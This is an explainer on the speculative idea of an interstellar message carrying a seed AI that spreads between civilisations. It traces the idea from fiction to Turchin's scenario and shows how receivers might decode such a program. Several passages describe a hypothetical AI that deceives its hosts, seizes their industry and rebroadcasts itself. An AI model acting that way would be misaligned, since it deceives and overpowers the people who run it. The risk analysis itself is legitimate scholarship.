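# Self-replicating information probes: could a dangerous AI spread between civilisations as a message?

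## What is a self-replicating information probe?

A self-replicating information probe is a hypothetical interstellar message that causes whoever receives it and follows its instructions to send copies onward. In the usual version, a civilisation, or an AI that has displaced one, uses a powerful transmitter to broadcast the description of a computer program and a plan of the machine that should run it. Thousands of years later, astronomers on another planet record the signal and work out what it contains. Somebody builds the machine, or simulates it in software, and starts the program, which turns out to be an AI far more capable than its hosts. The AI seizes their industry or talks them into handing it over, then builds transmitters and broadcasts the original message to stars further away.

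Nobody has confirmed a message of any kind from another civilisation. The literature on self-replicating information probes consists of a small number of papers, essays, forum posts and novels. Most of it is argument or guesswork, with a little calculation. The central question is whether a dangerous AI could spread from one civilisation to another by message, without spacecraft.

The listening half of the loop already exists. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly uses radio telescopes to look for signals that nature would not produce, and astronomers have done this since Frank Drake's Project Ozma in 1960. But detecting a signal does not mean understanding it. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student in astronomy at Berkeley, told io9 in *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* that his group did not try to decode what it picked up. A signal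 may also be a plain tone, which cannot carry a program. Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, quotes the astrophysicist Michael Garrett as saying that what a detection would mean depends heavily on whether the signal is a plain tone or carries information.

METI, messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, is the deliberate sending of signals to civilisations that might be out there. The loop requires a civilisation to be listening when the message arrives, and the AI to transmit once it has taken over. The message travels at the speed of light, which nothing can exceed, so a spacecraft launched on the day of the broadcast will always arrive later. The length of the delay depends on engines that nobody has built yet.

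The message might carry a superintelligence, which is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might instead carry a seed AI, a small program that can learn and improve itself until it becomes far more capable, while keeping its original goal. Sending each bit takes energy and time, and a seed AI could need a much shorter message than a finished superintelligence because it would grow on the receiver's computers. The idea of a seed AI comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexey Turchin builds his scenario on it in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, but he thinks a sender could succeed with a less capable program. He argues that a program would be dangerous enough if it beat humans at several kinds of game and outclassed them in astrophysics, electronics, computer science and game theory, whether or not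 it could pass for a person in conversation.

### Compared with a spacecraft

The idea's closest relative is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination and sends them on to other stars. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the theory of self-replicating machines. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler based an argument about interstellar exploration on that theory, and Robert Freitas published an engineering design for a probe. Freitas's spacecraft would deliver a seed factory of about 443 tons, which would spend 500 years expanding its own manufacturing capacity and then build new probes. Alex Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) describes how to build such a craft from asteroid material, though nobody has yet made one.

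| | Von Neumann probe | Message |
|---|---|---|
| What travels | A spacecraft, slower than light | A radio or light signal |
| Where the plans are | In memory on board | In the signal |
| What builds the next copy | A factory on board | The receiver's engineers and computers, then the AI |
| What it needs on arrival | Raw material and energy | A civilisation with receivers and computers |
| What leaves for the next star | New spacecraft | The same signal, from new transmitters |
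| If nobody is home | It can build anyway, or wait | It passes by |

The largest difference is that a message carries no factory. Freitas's probe could arrive at a dead system of rock and start work, whereas a message that reached the same system would achieve nothing, because nobody would be there to follow its instructions. George Dyson, a historian of technology, argues in Edge's *Interstellar Viruses* that once laboratories begin to decode and compile such a message, it uses their resources much as a virus uses those of a host cell. The host could be any civilisation that has discovered digital computing, which he thinks is about as close to a common denominator as different forms of intelligence will get. He also quotes Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that there is one field in which, instead of sending a picture of a cat, "you can send the cat itself".

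Unlike a virus, a self-replicating information probe needs its hosts to cooperate. A cell reads viral genes automatically because it shares a genetic code with the virus. Astronomers share no code with an alien sender, so the message has to include instructions for reading it and a reason to act on it. This makes it more like a chain letter than an infection, because the recipients can refuse.

A probe can wait in orbit for a million years until intelligent life evolves, but a signal passes a planet only once and is missed if nobody there has a radio telescope. The sender therefore has to keep transmitting for as long as there are civilisations left to reach. Each civilisation has a vulnerable period, when it can receive and run such a program but cannot yet defend itself against it. Earth could not have received a radio message before the 1930s, when Karl Jansky first detected radio waves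 from space, and could not have run a program from one until electronic computers arrived. Turchin supposes that the vulnerable period ends when a civilisation has its own powerful AI that can recognise the attack, and that it might last only a few decades.

Self-replicating spacecraft were attractive partly because the civilisation that launched them would pay for only the first few. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, quotes Tipler's argument that the descendants of these probes would visit the rest of the galaxy at no further cost to it. A replicating message keeps this advantage, because its receivers pay to send it on. But Tipler also thought that a probe had advantages over radio. Its builders need not guess which frequency the locals use, and on arrival it could put up something that nobody could overlook. His example was a soft-drink advertisement a thousand miles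 across, in orbit around the planet.

Ronald Bracewell proposed a different kind of probe in 1960. A Bracewell probe travels to a system that might have inhabitants, repeats their own radio signals back to them to get their attention, and then talks with them locally, avoiding the years of delay between stars. An alien AI running on Earth's computers would do the same job without a spacecraft. Probes and messages can also work together. Centauri Dreams quotes Ellery as noting that a civilisation could broadcast new designs to self-replicating probes already in place, and that such a probe could construct any other device. The probe would build from the transmitted plans, so the sender would not have to persuade another civilisation to do anything.

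### Dangers that resemble it

A message could be deadly without being able to copy itself. In *Could a single alien message destroy us?*, a video script first drafted by Matthew Barnett, astronomers publish alien instructions for an unexplained device, which turns out to be an antimatter bomb that anyone can make from household materials. The story is deliberately unrealistic, but it is easy to imagine why someone would send such a message. Hippke and Learned (2018) point out in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* that a malicious message would cost its sender less than a fleet of battleships. But a dead civilisation can't transmit anything, so the bomb recipe reaches only the planets that the original sender can reach. A replicating message has to keep its hosts, or at least their industry, working until the new transmitters are running.

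Another proposed kind of probe is a computer virus that infects the receiver's machines without human help. Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab, warned in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) that SETI signals might contain harmful information, and he took the unaided virus seriously. Computer specialists mostly did not. Such a virus would have to exploit the exact workings of software that its author had never seen. In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, a rebuttal that the SETI League (2005) publicised, Leech made many assumptions in the alien's favour and still put the chance of success for a single blind attempt at about 10^-2008. Several of his inputs are guesses, but no reasonable correction would make success likely. Siemion allowed that a sender with very deep knowledge of the software might manage it, but added that such a sender would find easier targets in satellite ground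 stations and mobile phones.

Leech's number has little bearing on the loop described above, because its sender does not have to guess how Earth's computers work. The message describes a simple computer of its own, and humans do the translating. Cooper makes the same distinction. He thinks people are probably safe from alien viruses, but calls downloading an alien AI a far greater risk, though still a small one.

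Most public argument about contact concerns the fear that by transmitting, Earth will reveal its position to someone who may then harm it. Hippke and Learned cite work ranging from pleas for silence to a scheme for cloaking the planet with lasers. In that scenario, the harm would have to cross space after Earth transmits. With a replicating message, the harm is in the incoming signal, so only a planet that listens is exposed, whether or not it transmits. Turchin ranks listening as more dangerous than transmitting, partly because the consequences would be immediate and partly because signals can come from much further away. That ranking holds only if the rest of his scenario does, and by his own account most people in SETI dismiss the risk.

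The existing names blur these distinctions. Carrigan's "SETI Hacker", reported in SC Media's *ET could hack internet*, is a loose term for a malevolent signal. Turchin's "SETI-attack" means a transmission that describes an AI aimed at copying itself. Dyson's "interstellar virus" need not be hostile. An io9 article uses the term "a self-replicating information system". It also reports a suggestion by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković that such systems may have evolved on their own in the network of an advanced civilisation that may no longer exist.

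### What has to be true

For the loop to close once and then keep going, seven things have to hold.

1. Senders exist. At least one civilisation, or one AI that outlived its makers, can broadcast across interstellar distances and has some reason to broadcast this. Turchin stresses that one is enough, since the copies would do the rest.
2. A superintelligence fits in a message. Some program must be short enough to transmit in a tolerable time and still able to grow into one on hardware that the receiver owns or can build.
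3. Strangers can decode it. They share no language with the sender and will usually wait longer than a lifetime for the answer to a question. A rough understanding will not do, either, because a program with mistakes in it may not run.
4. Someone runs it. Siemion doubted that humanity would ever blindly follow alien blueprints. Against this, one reckless group might be enough, and inspection may not help the careful ones: Carrigan, whom Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes, observed that a message could easily be too large for its intent to show.
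5. It gains control. The AI has to get from a computer, perhaps a closely guarded one, to command of enough energy and industry to matter, whether by force, fraud or consent.
6. It rebroadcasts. An AI that conquers a planet and then spends its resources on something else is a catastrophe for the planet, but the chain stops there.
7. Enough new receivers arise in range. Other civilisations must enter their vulnerable periods where the signal is strong enough to read, and before any spacecraft from the sender's side gets to them.

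The first five would be enough to ruin a single civilisation. Only the last two turn the message into something that spreads, and the seventh has a simple arithmetic to it, borrowed from the study of epidemics. Suppose that the broadcasts of a converted civilisation reach *n* others during their vulnerable periods, counting only those that no other converted civilisation has reached first, and that a fraction *p* of these decode the message, run it, lose control and begin to transmit. The reproduction number, the average number of new broadcasting civilisations that each converted one produces, is then

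*R* = *n* × *p*.

If *n* is 50 and one receiver in a hundred is converted, *R* is 0.5. A single sender then leads, on average, to *R*/(1 − *R*) = 1 further conversion in total before the spread stops. If *n* is 500 at the same conversion rate, *R* is 5 and the number of broadcasters multiplies until fresh receivers run out. So a message that nearly everyone ignores could still spread in a crowded universe, and even a very persuasive one could die out if receivers are scarce.

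Nobody knows *n* or *p*, and some of the seven assumptions are easier to check than others. Ordinary physics is enough to calculate how long a message of a given size takes to send, once the transmitter, receiver and distance are fixed, and how much sooner a signal would arrive than a spacecraft travelling at any assumed speed. The assumptions about decoding, temptation and takeover rest on argument, with a little support from experience with people and their computers. The number of senders and receivers is a guess based on the one inhabited planet we know of. Turchin, who takes the danger more seriously than almost anyone, concedes that the right combination of conditions is not very probable and that one may regard the risk as minor. He still recommends precautions, because humanity could go extinct.

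## Where did the idea come from?

Most of the loop existed in fiction before any scientist published a warning about it. Cooper traces the idea of downloading an alien AI from space to *A for Andromeda*, a BBC television series from 1961, a year after Project Ozma. The astrophysicist Fred Hoyle created the series and wrote it with John Elliot. In it, scientists receive a radio message from the Andromeda Galaxy with plans for an advanced computer and a program to run on it. They build the computer, which works out a genetic code that leads to a living young woman, Andromeda. She becomes the computer's slave, and together they design technology for the military. In Turchin's retelling, the humans are suspicious at first but go ahead out of greed for the technology. The main characters later realise that the computer is hostile and destroy it, and Andromeda dies.

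Later versions mostly keep Hoyle and Elliot's two-part message, a machine and the program that runs on it, and the bait, something the receivers want badly enough to ignore their doubts. In their story, the Andromeda Galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the senders could not have guided the attack, and the program had to learn about humans after it arrived. The computer loses before it controls the planet, and Earth never becomes a transmitter. In *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, Turchin gives two reasons scientists had for treating the plot as only fiction: most of them did not believe in strong AI, meaning a machine with general intelligence like a person's, and until recently nobody could make an organism from its genetic code alone.

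Some astronomers in SETI did take strong AI seriously, but they feared it for a different reason. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) quotes the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who warned in 1965 that the creation of "artificial intelligent beings" might bring on a crisis fatal to a civilisation. At the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, scientists spent an afternoon discussing whether AI would revolutionise the world or destroy it. This mattered to them because a civilisation that dies young has little time to transmit. On this view, an AI that destroys its makers reduces the number of signals to detect, whereas in the replicating-message scenario it sends more of them. Shklovsky and Carl Sagan came a little closer to the later idea in their 1966 book, which described a kind of AI that could send such a message. They expected humans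 to build artificial beings that could improve themselves and would probably live much longer than people.

In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists receive a message and try to work out what it means, a step that Hoyle and Elliot made look easy. Turchin describes the message as appearing to have some form of intelligence encoded in it, and Cooper notes that Lem touches on the idea of aliens sending instructions for potentially dangerous substances. But the novel has no takeover or onward broadcast, and Lem never settles what the message is. Cooper thinks a real message might well stay just as ambiguous. Such ambiguity is a serious objection to the scenario, because an alien AI can deceive only people who have understood enough of the signal to run it.

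Two later novels bear on who might send a message and why anyone would build what it described. In James Gunn's *The Listeners* (1972), the senders are a dead species from a planet of the star Capella whose automatic transmitters are still running, so a message can outlive the civilisation that sent it. In Sagan's *Contact* (1985), people build an alien machine without knowing what it does, and some of them fear that it is a weapon. Turchin reports that Sagan's characters conclude that aliens could find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. That is a fair point about nearby aliens with spacecraft, but if the sender is thousands of light-years away, a message may be the only thing that can arrive soon.

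### Moravec closes the loop

None of these stories has a message that makes its receivers send it on. Turchin finds that step in *Mind Children* (1988), a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. In the scenario he attributes to Moravec, humans download a program from space through SETI, an AI that promises its owner new opportunities. The AI fools the humans, makes millions of copies of itself and destroys the humans. It then uses the planet's resources to send "child" copies to many other planets, its future prey.

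This is Turchin's summary of Moravec, and some of the emphasis may be Turchin's too. He uses almost the same few words in his early essay and his 2018 paper. If the summary is accurate, Moravec had combined an AI in a message, hosts who run it, a takeover by deception and a rebroadcast to several planets at once. Such a rebroadcast would allow the reproduction number to exceed one. The summary contains no account of who sent the first copy, how the hosts decoded it, or why a spacecraft would not have reached them first.

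Turchin compares the strategy to a virus's or a digger wasp's. The wasp paralyses an insect and leaves it as food for its young. It is the closer match for a program that destroys its hosts, but the AI needs factories, power stations and antennas, while a wasp larva needs only the insect. In 1988, none of that infrastructure would have run for long without people.

Moravec expected that machines would soon no longer need people. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) predicted that general-purpose robots would become practical around the year 2000. They would start in factories, where they would do light assembly and help to build and test other robots, among other jobs. By about 2030, he expected their makers to be able to buy superb intellectual abilities ready-made from the AI industry. A downloaded AI arriving in such a world could do without its hosts. The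 article contains the premises behind the alien program, though not the program itself.

The main premise is that a mind is a program, which any sufficiently powerful computer can run. Moravec estimated the power it would need by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's results to the brain, each reporting about ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to calculate one such result:

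1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

That was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10 trillion instructions per second for a human mind. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty.

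The factor of 10,000 is a guess and could be far off. But any estimate of this kind implies that a civilisation can build radio telescopes long before it can run a mind at a useful speed. By Moravec's figures, a human-level program that arrived in 1989 would have run on a Cray 2 at one ten-thousandth of human speed, doing less than an hour of thinking in a year. So the vulnerable period begins later than the invention of the computer, unless the program is much more efficient than a brain.

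If a mind is a program, its owner can copy it, store it on tape and transmit it. Moravec described a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a simulation, one layer at a time, while the patient stays awake and checks that nothing feels different. The resulting mind could travel between planets as a laser message. In his example, a traveller visits a neutron star. She first finds a way to build a robot there out of neutron matter, then transmits her mind into it, explores, and beams herself home with the new memories. This is very close to the SETI scenario, but it involves no deception because the traveller builds her own receiver.

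Moravec also had a peaceful version. He thought that the minds of the solar system would merge into a single civilisation and spread outwards like a bubble. If it met another bubble, the two might negotiate a merger, which would only require a way to translate between their memory formats. He wrote that this process might convert the entire universe into one thinking entity. This version uses the same technology as the predatory one, but the program has a different goal and the other side is strong enough to negotiate.

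### Life as code

The physicist Vahe Gurzadyan started from genes instead of minds. In 2005 Gurzadyan, in *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox*, proposed that living things could cross space as compressed code. The proposal now goes by the name of information panspermia, after panspermia, the older theory that life itself travels between planets. His starting point was that a program that can recreate something may be far shorter than a complete file describing it. Kolmogorov complexity is a measure of how short the program can be. For an object *x*,

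*K*(*x*) = the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs *x*.

A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. No program that prints a typical random string is much shorter than the string itself.

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proved that the choice of computer makes little difference to the complexity of *x*. Between two machines that use different programming languages, the complexity differs by no more than a constant, which is the same for every *x*. A sender who knows nothing about the receiver's computers could therefore compress the message for its own machine, and the receiver would need only one extra program, of fixed length, to make a local computer imitate the alien one. The theorem guarantees that this program exists, but whoever writes it must first find out how the alien machine works.

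Gurzadyan applied the idea to the human genome, which has about 2.9 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. He put its complexity below 10^11 bits. This limit is very loose, since two bits per letter come to about 6 billion bits before any compression, and nearly half of the genome is repeated sequences, which compress well. Other species would add little because they share so much with humans. About 99% of mouse genes, for example, are similar to human ones. He concluded that a compressed string, which he likened to Noah's ark, would be enough to recover all life on Earth, and that large antennas could send it across the galaxy.

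But a genome does nothing by itself. It needs a living cell to read it, or a machine that can do the same job, and a lifeless planet has neither. Gurzadyan's solution was to send self-reproducing von Neumann machines first. At a thousandth of the speed of light, one would take about 3,000 years to reach a star one parsec (3.26 light-years) away, and he calculated that a network of them could cover the galaxy in about 30 million years. After that, transmitting "packed travellers" might become as ordinary as air travel. In this version, spacecraft have to arrive before any message is useful, there is nobody to deceive, and the organisms' code contains no instruction to retransmit it.

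In George Dyson's version, digital organisms travel from place to place as signals and need a civilisation to run them. In his 2009 essay for Edge, he argued that such an organism can survive even if it has only a tiny chance of finding one, because sending it takes so few resources. He also expected people to copy the program widely before anyone understood it. His organisms did not have to be intelligent, and he did not explain how one would get from a laboratory computer to a transmitter.

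Dyson had described the theory to the physicist Edward Teller over lunch about ten years earlier. He told Teller not to look for an intelligible signal, since any efficient transmission would look like noise to outsiders. Gurzadyan reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics, because a fully compressed string looks random. This is a difficulty for a replicating message, because strangers have to notice it before they can run it. Teller advised Dyson to write a science fiction book about the idea. Dyson said that someone probably had. "Probably," Teller answered, "someone has not," although *Mind Children* had been in print for about a decade.

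### The SETI journals

Richard Carrigan, the Fermilab physicist who warned of a "SETI hacker", also began with fiction. Centauri Dreams reports that in 1970 the magazine *Analog* serialised *The Siren Stars*, a story he wrote with Nancy Carrigan. According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), he first raised the worry with scientists at a bioastronomy conference in 2002, in the paper that appeared two years later as *The Ultimate Hacker*. He compared the risk to biological contamination from space, which scientists already accepted as a remote possibility and had taken precautions against with the first Moon rocks in 1969. He wanted similar precautions for signals.

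Carrigan was thinking of SETI@home in particular, a Berkeley project that sent recordings from a radio telescope to millions of volunteers, whose home computers searched them for signals. Sample (2005), in *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, reported Carrigan's fear that the project could spread something harmful across the internet before anyone had checked it. Carrigan complained that the aliens of science fiction are all bad, while scientists assume that real ones are all good and "simply want to get in touch". His second paper, *Do Potential SETI Signals Need to Be Decontaminated?*, came out in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006.

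As Turchin describes it, Carrigan also suggested in the 2006 paper that a signal might contain bait, which would encourage people to build a dangerous device from designs in the message. This was more plausible than the claim that a signal could infect computers without human help, but it was overshadowed when computer specialists rejected that claim. A commenter on the Centauri Dreams article made much the same point as Carrigan, and added that the code could be too strange for anyone to make safe and that people all over the world would run it once it was public. Friendly senders would probably foresee this problem, so we should expect their messages to be fairly simple. The harm Carrigan described was to Earth and did not depend on the signal going any further.

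Turchin combined the bait and the rebroadcast in a single scenario. *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?* (IEET, 2010) discusses a talk in which he presented it. He assumed the senders were between a thousand and a million light-years away, near enough for radio but too far for travel. His essay divides the attack into 15 stages, and in the last the AI probably turns the matter of the solar system into a transmitter like the one that sent it. The 2018 paper adds a model of how the attack would depend on the distances between civilisations. In the same year, Hippke and Learned argued that nobody can be certain of making a complex message safe. In Matthew Barnett's later video script, the threat is a recipe for an antimatter bomb, which requires neither an AI nor a rebroadcast.

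### *Pluribus*

The idea reached a much larger audience through *Pluribus*, a television series on Apple's streaming service. In Cooper's summary, astronomers at the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico, detect a signal that repeats every 78 seconds. It comes from Kepler-22, a real star about 600 light-years away with a planet in its habitable zone. The signal contains instructions for making a virus out of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Scientists make the virus, which escapes from the laboratory and joins everyone on Earth except 13 immune people into one hive mind.

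In *Pluribus*, the message carries the recipe for an organism instead of an AI, and human bodies take the place of the computer. This attack is harder to believe because, as Cooper points out, viruses on Earth are closely adapted to the species they infect, so an alien one would probably not affect humans at all. The plan in *A for Andromeda* is more believable in this respect, since the computer is already on Earth when it designs an organism and can study the local biology first. Cooper's account of *Pluribus* ends with the takeover. For the series to contain a full self-replicating information probe, the hive mind would also have to broadcast the recipe to other stars.

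Cooper used the series to ask whether SETI is safe. Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics and is vice-chair of the International Academy of Astronautics' SETI committee, told him that the concern was legitimate. Garrett suggested that scientists could study a downloaded program in quarantine, with no network connection, but he doubted that this would remove the risk if the program came from a very advanced civilisation. He is also leading the revision of SETI's Declaration of Principles, the field's voluntary rules for handling a detection. The draft does not expressly address harmful messages, but it asks researchers to store their data securely, which might help indirectly. Cooper compares the risk to that of crossing a road with care.

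Charbonneau argues that people's hopes and fears about their own technology shape what they expect to find in space. The history of this idea fits her argument rather well. In 1961, during the Cold War, the imagined threat was a computer that designed weapons. In 2002, it was a virus on home computers, which millions of people had just connected to SETI@home. In 2026, Garrett told Cooper that aliens might send a large language model, which he thought could give humans "huge insight into their world".

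## How would a receiver get from a signal to a running program?

People who received a large language model from space, like the one Garrett imagines, could use it only if they recognised it as a program. In his 2018 paper, Turchin sets out one possible route from first detection to a running AI. He justifies it with the computer security rule that an attacker needs to find only one hole, while a defender has to close them all. The rule is true, but Turchin's route is a hole only if every stage of it works.

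### From beacon to pictures

The sender first builds a beacon that distant astronomers can see and cannot easily explain as natural. Turchin's example is a star inside a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors that would make the star's light look strange. Astronomers who notice the beacon then point better instruments at the same place, where a much weaker radio source is sending a stream of ones and zeros.

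Astronomers would probably try to explain the beacon as a natural object, as they do with most strange things in the sky. But they might still find the second signal if the beacon seemed odd enough to be worth a closer look. When the star KIC 8462852 dimmed irregularly, they checked it for radio transmissions and found none.

Reading the data stream is harder than noticing it. Shostak (2018) points out in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* that SETI's radio receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes. This helps a faint transmission stand out from the noise but destroys any message. At Turchin's suggested rate of 100 bits a second, a ten-second average would blend 1,000 bits into one reading. Cooper mentions a possible real case, the "Wow!" signal that the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded in 1977. If it was artificial, it may have come from so far away that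 the telescope could detect only its energy.

Averaging protects people only until they know the signal is there. Astronomers would then record it without averaging and build larger telescopes if needed. In Turchin's scenario, the sender repeats the whole transmission in a loop, probably lasting less than a year, so nobody has to catch the beginning.

The loop also helps with errors, which matter because one wrong bit can stop a program from working. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, notes that the Earth's rotation will regularly turn a telescope away from the source. Receivers who have recorded the loop several times can fill the gaps and, where the copies disagree, use the most common value. McConnell, a communication systems engineer, prefers error-correcting codes, which waste less of the signal, but the receivers would have to learn how those work.

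Turchin's sender begins with pictures. The sender scans each picture line by line into a string of bits, as early television did, and puts one marker at the end of each line and another at the end of the frame. Receivers who notice the repeated line marker can cut the string at those points and stack the lines to see the picture, and a series of frames makes a film.

Turchin has "no doubt" that the receivers will recognise the pictures. He argues that eyes evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth, so anyone who can build a radio receiver will almost certainly understand a flat image of solid objects. But all those eyes evolved on the same planet, and most animals with eyes can't read a diagram.

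An art project called A Sign in Space has tried something similar on humans. In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message, which three observatories on Earth received. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), about 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in only ten days, but it took a year for a father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, to decode it. The message was a picture of five amino acids, in which blocks of 1, 6, 7 and 8 pixels stood for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, after their atomic numbers. The Independent's *Remember the ‘alien’ signal sent by Mars orbiter?* reports that people still disagree about what the picture was meant to convey.

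These receivers could not agree on what the message was about, even though they belonged to the same species as the sender and had learned the same chemistry. However, a year is a short wait for a message that has travelled for thousands of years, and a sender who wanted to be understood would presumably provide more than one picture.

### From symbols to a computer

Turchin next relies on the fact that sender and receiver must both be able to build a radio. He expects both to know resistors, capacitors and transistors by sight. The sender transmits images that show a photograph of a component beside its symbol. Once the receivers have learned the symbols, the sender can transmit the circuit diagram of a simple computer.

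The photographs are a weak point. Human engineers built radios from glass valves for decades before they had transistors, and most transistors today are too small to see. An alien component might look like nothing on Earth. But the sender could leave out the photographs and define each part by what it does. An AND gate, one of the basic elements of a computer, has two inputs and one output, and four lines describe it completely:

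| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

McConnell suggests that a sender might describe a whole computing system in terms of such gates. The receivers could then simulate it without knowing what the alien hardware looked like.

The description can be short because a very simple machine can run any program. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. It follows a small table of rules that lists, for each symbol and internal state, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some of these machines are universal, which means that if the tape begins with a description of another computer, they can produce whatever that computer would have produced, given enough tape and time.

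The sender has to explain only one small table, and the explanation stays the same length however complicated the program is. By Turchin's count, a Turing machine needs six commands and a few tens of transistors, and a variant called the Wang machine needs only four commands. Someone has built a Turing machine out of Lego. This simplicity makes Kolmogorov's theorem more useful to a sender, because a human programmer could write a program to imitate an alien computer this simple in an afternoon.

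The simplest computers are also extremely slow, since they may need thousands of steps to do what an ordinary processor does in one. Turchin answers that people would simulate the machine on modern computers, at trillions of operations per second, instead of building it. The first program could also be a loader, which sets up a faster computer for the main program to run on.

Turchin overstates how easily people would recognise the code for a Turing machine. There are endless ways to write the machine's table of rules as ones and zeros, and none looks much like a computer to someone who doesn't know the encoding, so the sender has to teach the receivers how to read it.

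### Teaching by example

The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published the best-known attempt at such a course in 1960. He designed his language, Lincos (short for *lingua cosmica*), for readers who share no language or culture with the sender. It begins with numbers and arithmetic, and later moves on to time and behaviour. Freudenthal taught behaviour through conversations between two characters, Ha and Hb. One sets a mathematical problem, the other answers, and the first approves or disapproves. After enough of these conversations, a reader might work out the words for asking, good and bad.

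Paul Fitzpatrick, then at MIT, turned the idea into a programming language called CosmicOS. The lessons in CosmicOS's *Coding for contact* start with mathematics and logic, use these to show how to run a program, and then present programs that act out small scenes, much as Ha and Hb do. On the project's blog, CosmicOS (2014), Fitzpatrick explained that he wanted to use simulations to describe a world compactly. He left out any real information about the physical universe, partly because we might not want to tell strangers too much about ourselves.

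The message uses only four symbols. Two are the digits 0 and 1, and the other two work as opening and closing brackets. The project page for CosmicOS labels them 0, 1, 2 and 3 and prints the start of the message, which looks like this with line breaks and spaces added:

```
0001     0 2233
00011    0 2233
000111   0 2233
0001111  0 2233
```

The run of ones grows by one each time, and everything else stays the same. A reader could guess that the lines stand for one, two, three and four, and that 2233 marks the end of a statement. The count continues for some time, and then a new series begins with two ones, goes on to three and skips four, so it probably lists the prime numbers.

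Once the reader has numbers, the sender can use them to teach an operation. McConnell gives an example in which "?" is a symbol that the reader has never seen. Four of his lines are enough to show how it works:

```
1 ? 1 = 2
1 ? 2 = 3
2 ? 2 = 4
4 ? 0 = 4
```

The third line would fit multiplication as well as addition, but the first fits only addition, because one times one is one. McConnell would use the same method to teach subtraction, comparison, instructions of the form "if this, do that", a way to store data and a way to define reusable functions. Together these make a programming language. Any program, however long, can be broken down into a small set of such operations.

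The reader still has to share some assumptions with the sender, because any finite list of examples fits infinitely many rules. For example, "Add the numbers, unless one of them is over a million, in which case answer zero" fits all four lines above. The lesson works only if both sides prefer the simpler rule. They probably would, because a species that did not look for simple rules would have trouble learning enough physics to build a radio telescope. If the sender also includes small programs with their correct results, readers can check their guesses, because anyone who has misread a rule will get the wrong answers.

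Words about the world are much harder to teach. A reader can't learn what "star", "gift" or "danger" means from arithmetic alone, so the sender has to point to something that both sides can observe. McConnell suggests sending a simulation of the sender's planetary system, which would be a short program. If human astronomers could see the same planets around the source of the signal, they would know what at least some of the symbols referred to.

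A program does not need any of those words to run. Receivers could learn how to run it from arithmetic alone and still have no idea what it was for. The promises that are supposed to tempt them would be much harder to communicate than the program itself.

### Tests without a key

No one seems to have published a test of whether someone without a key can work through Lincos or CosmicOS from beginning to end. The closest is a small experiment described in *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009). Busch devised a coding scheme and used it to write a 75-kilobit message (about nine kilobytes). Reddick deciphered the message accurately without being told what it contained. They concluded that the design could work as a general structure for messages to aliens who can detect narrow-band radio signals.

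This test had only one message and one reader, who was the author's collaborator. In *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), René Heller argues that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth because it would need two technological civilisations that had developed astronomy independently. Earlier tests had also used only a few readers, whose education was usually similar to the sender's. Heller posted a pretend message online to reach people with no training in this kind of work, which gave him a more varied, though still entirely human, group of readers.

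The tests are more relevant to the loop than to communication with aliens in general, because here humans are the receivers. But the senders in the tests were also human, so the tests are weak evidence about whether an alien that had never met a human could design a message for us.

### From lessons to a program

If the lessons work, the receivers can move on to the main program. It will probably look like noise, since the sender has good reason to compress it and add error protection. McConnell proposes mixing uncompressed lessons into the transmission and using them to define an "unpack" function, which turns the encoded blocks back into usable data. Carrigan also expected the message to include its own decompression method, which the sender would want to make as clear as possible, in *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a 2003 Space.com report that survives in a rewritten copy.

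One of McConnell's readers, who had written scientific software for over 13 years, did not believe any of this could work. He had often struggled to maintain code that he or his colleagues had written recently, and he thought alien software would be hopeless even if it were designed to be readable. Another reader replied that people regularly work out what malicious software does without seeing the original code, even when the software is designed to make this difficult.

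But the receivers can run the program without understanding it, just as most people open a compressed photograph without knowing how the compression works. They need an accurate interpreter, the software that carries out the program's instructions one at a time. McConnell warns that humans already run, without understanding them, their own AI systems, which learn from examples and behave in ways outsiders cannot predict. The programmer's objection is still a good reason to doubt that anyone could inspect an alien AI and declare it safe.

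### Could the signal do it unaided?

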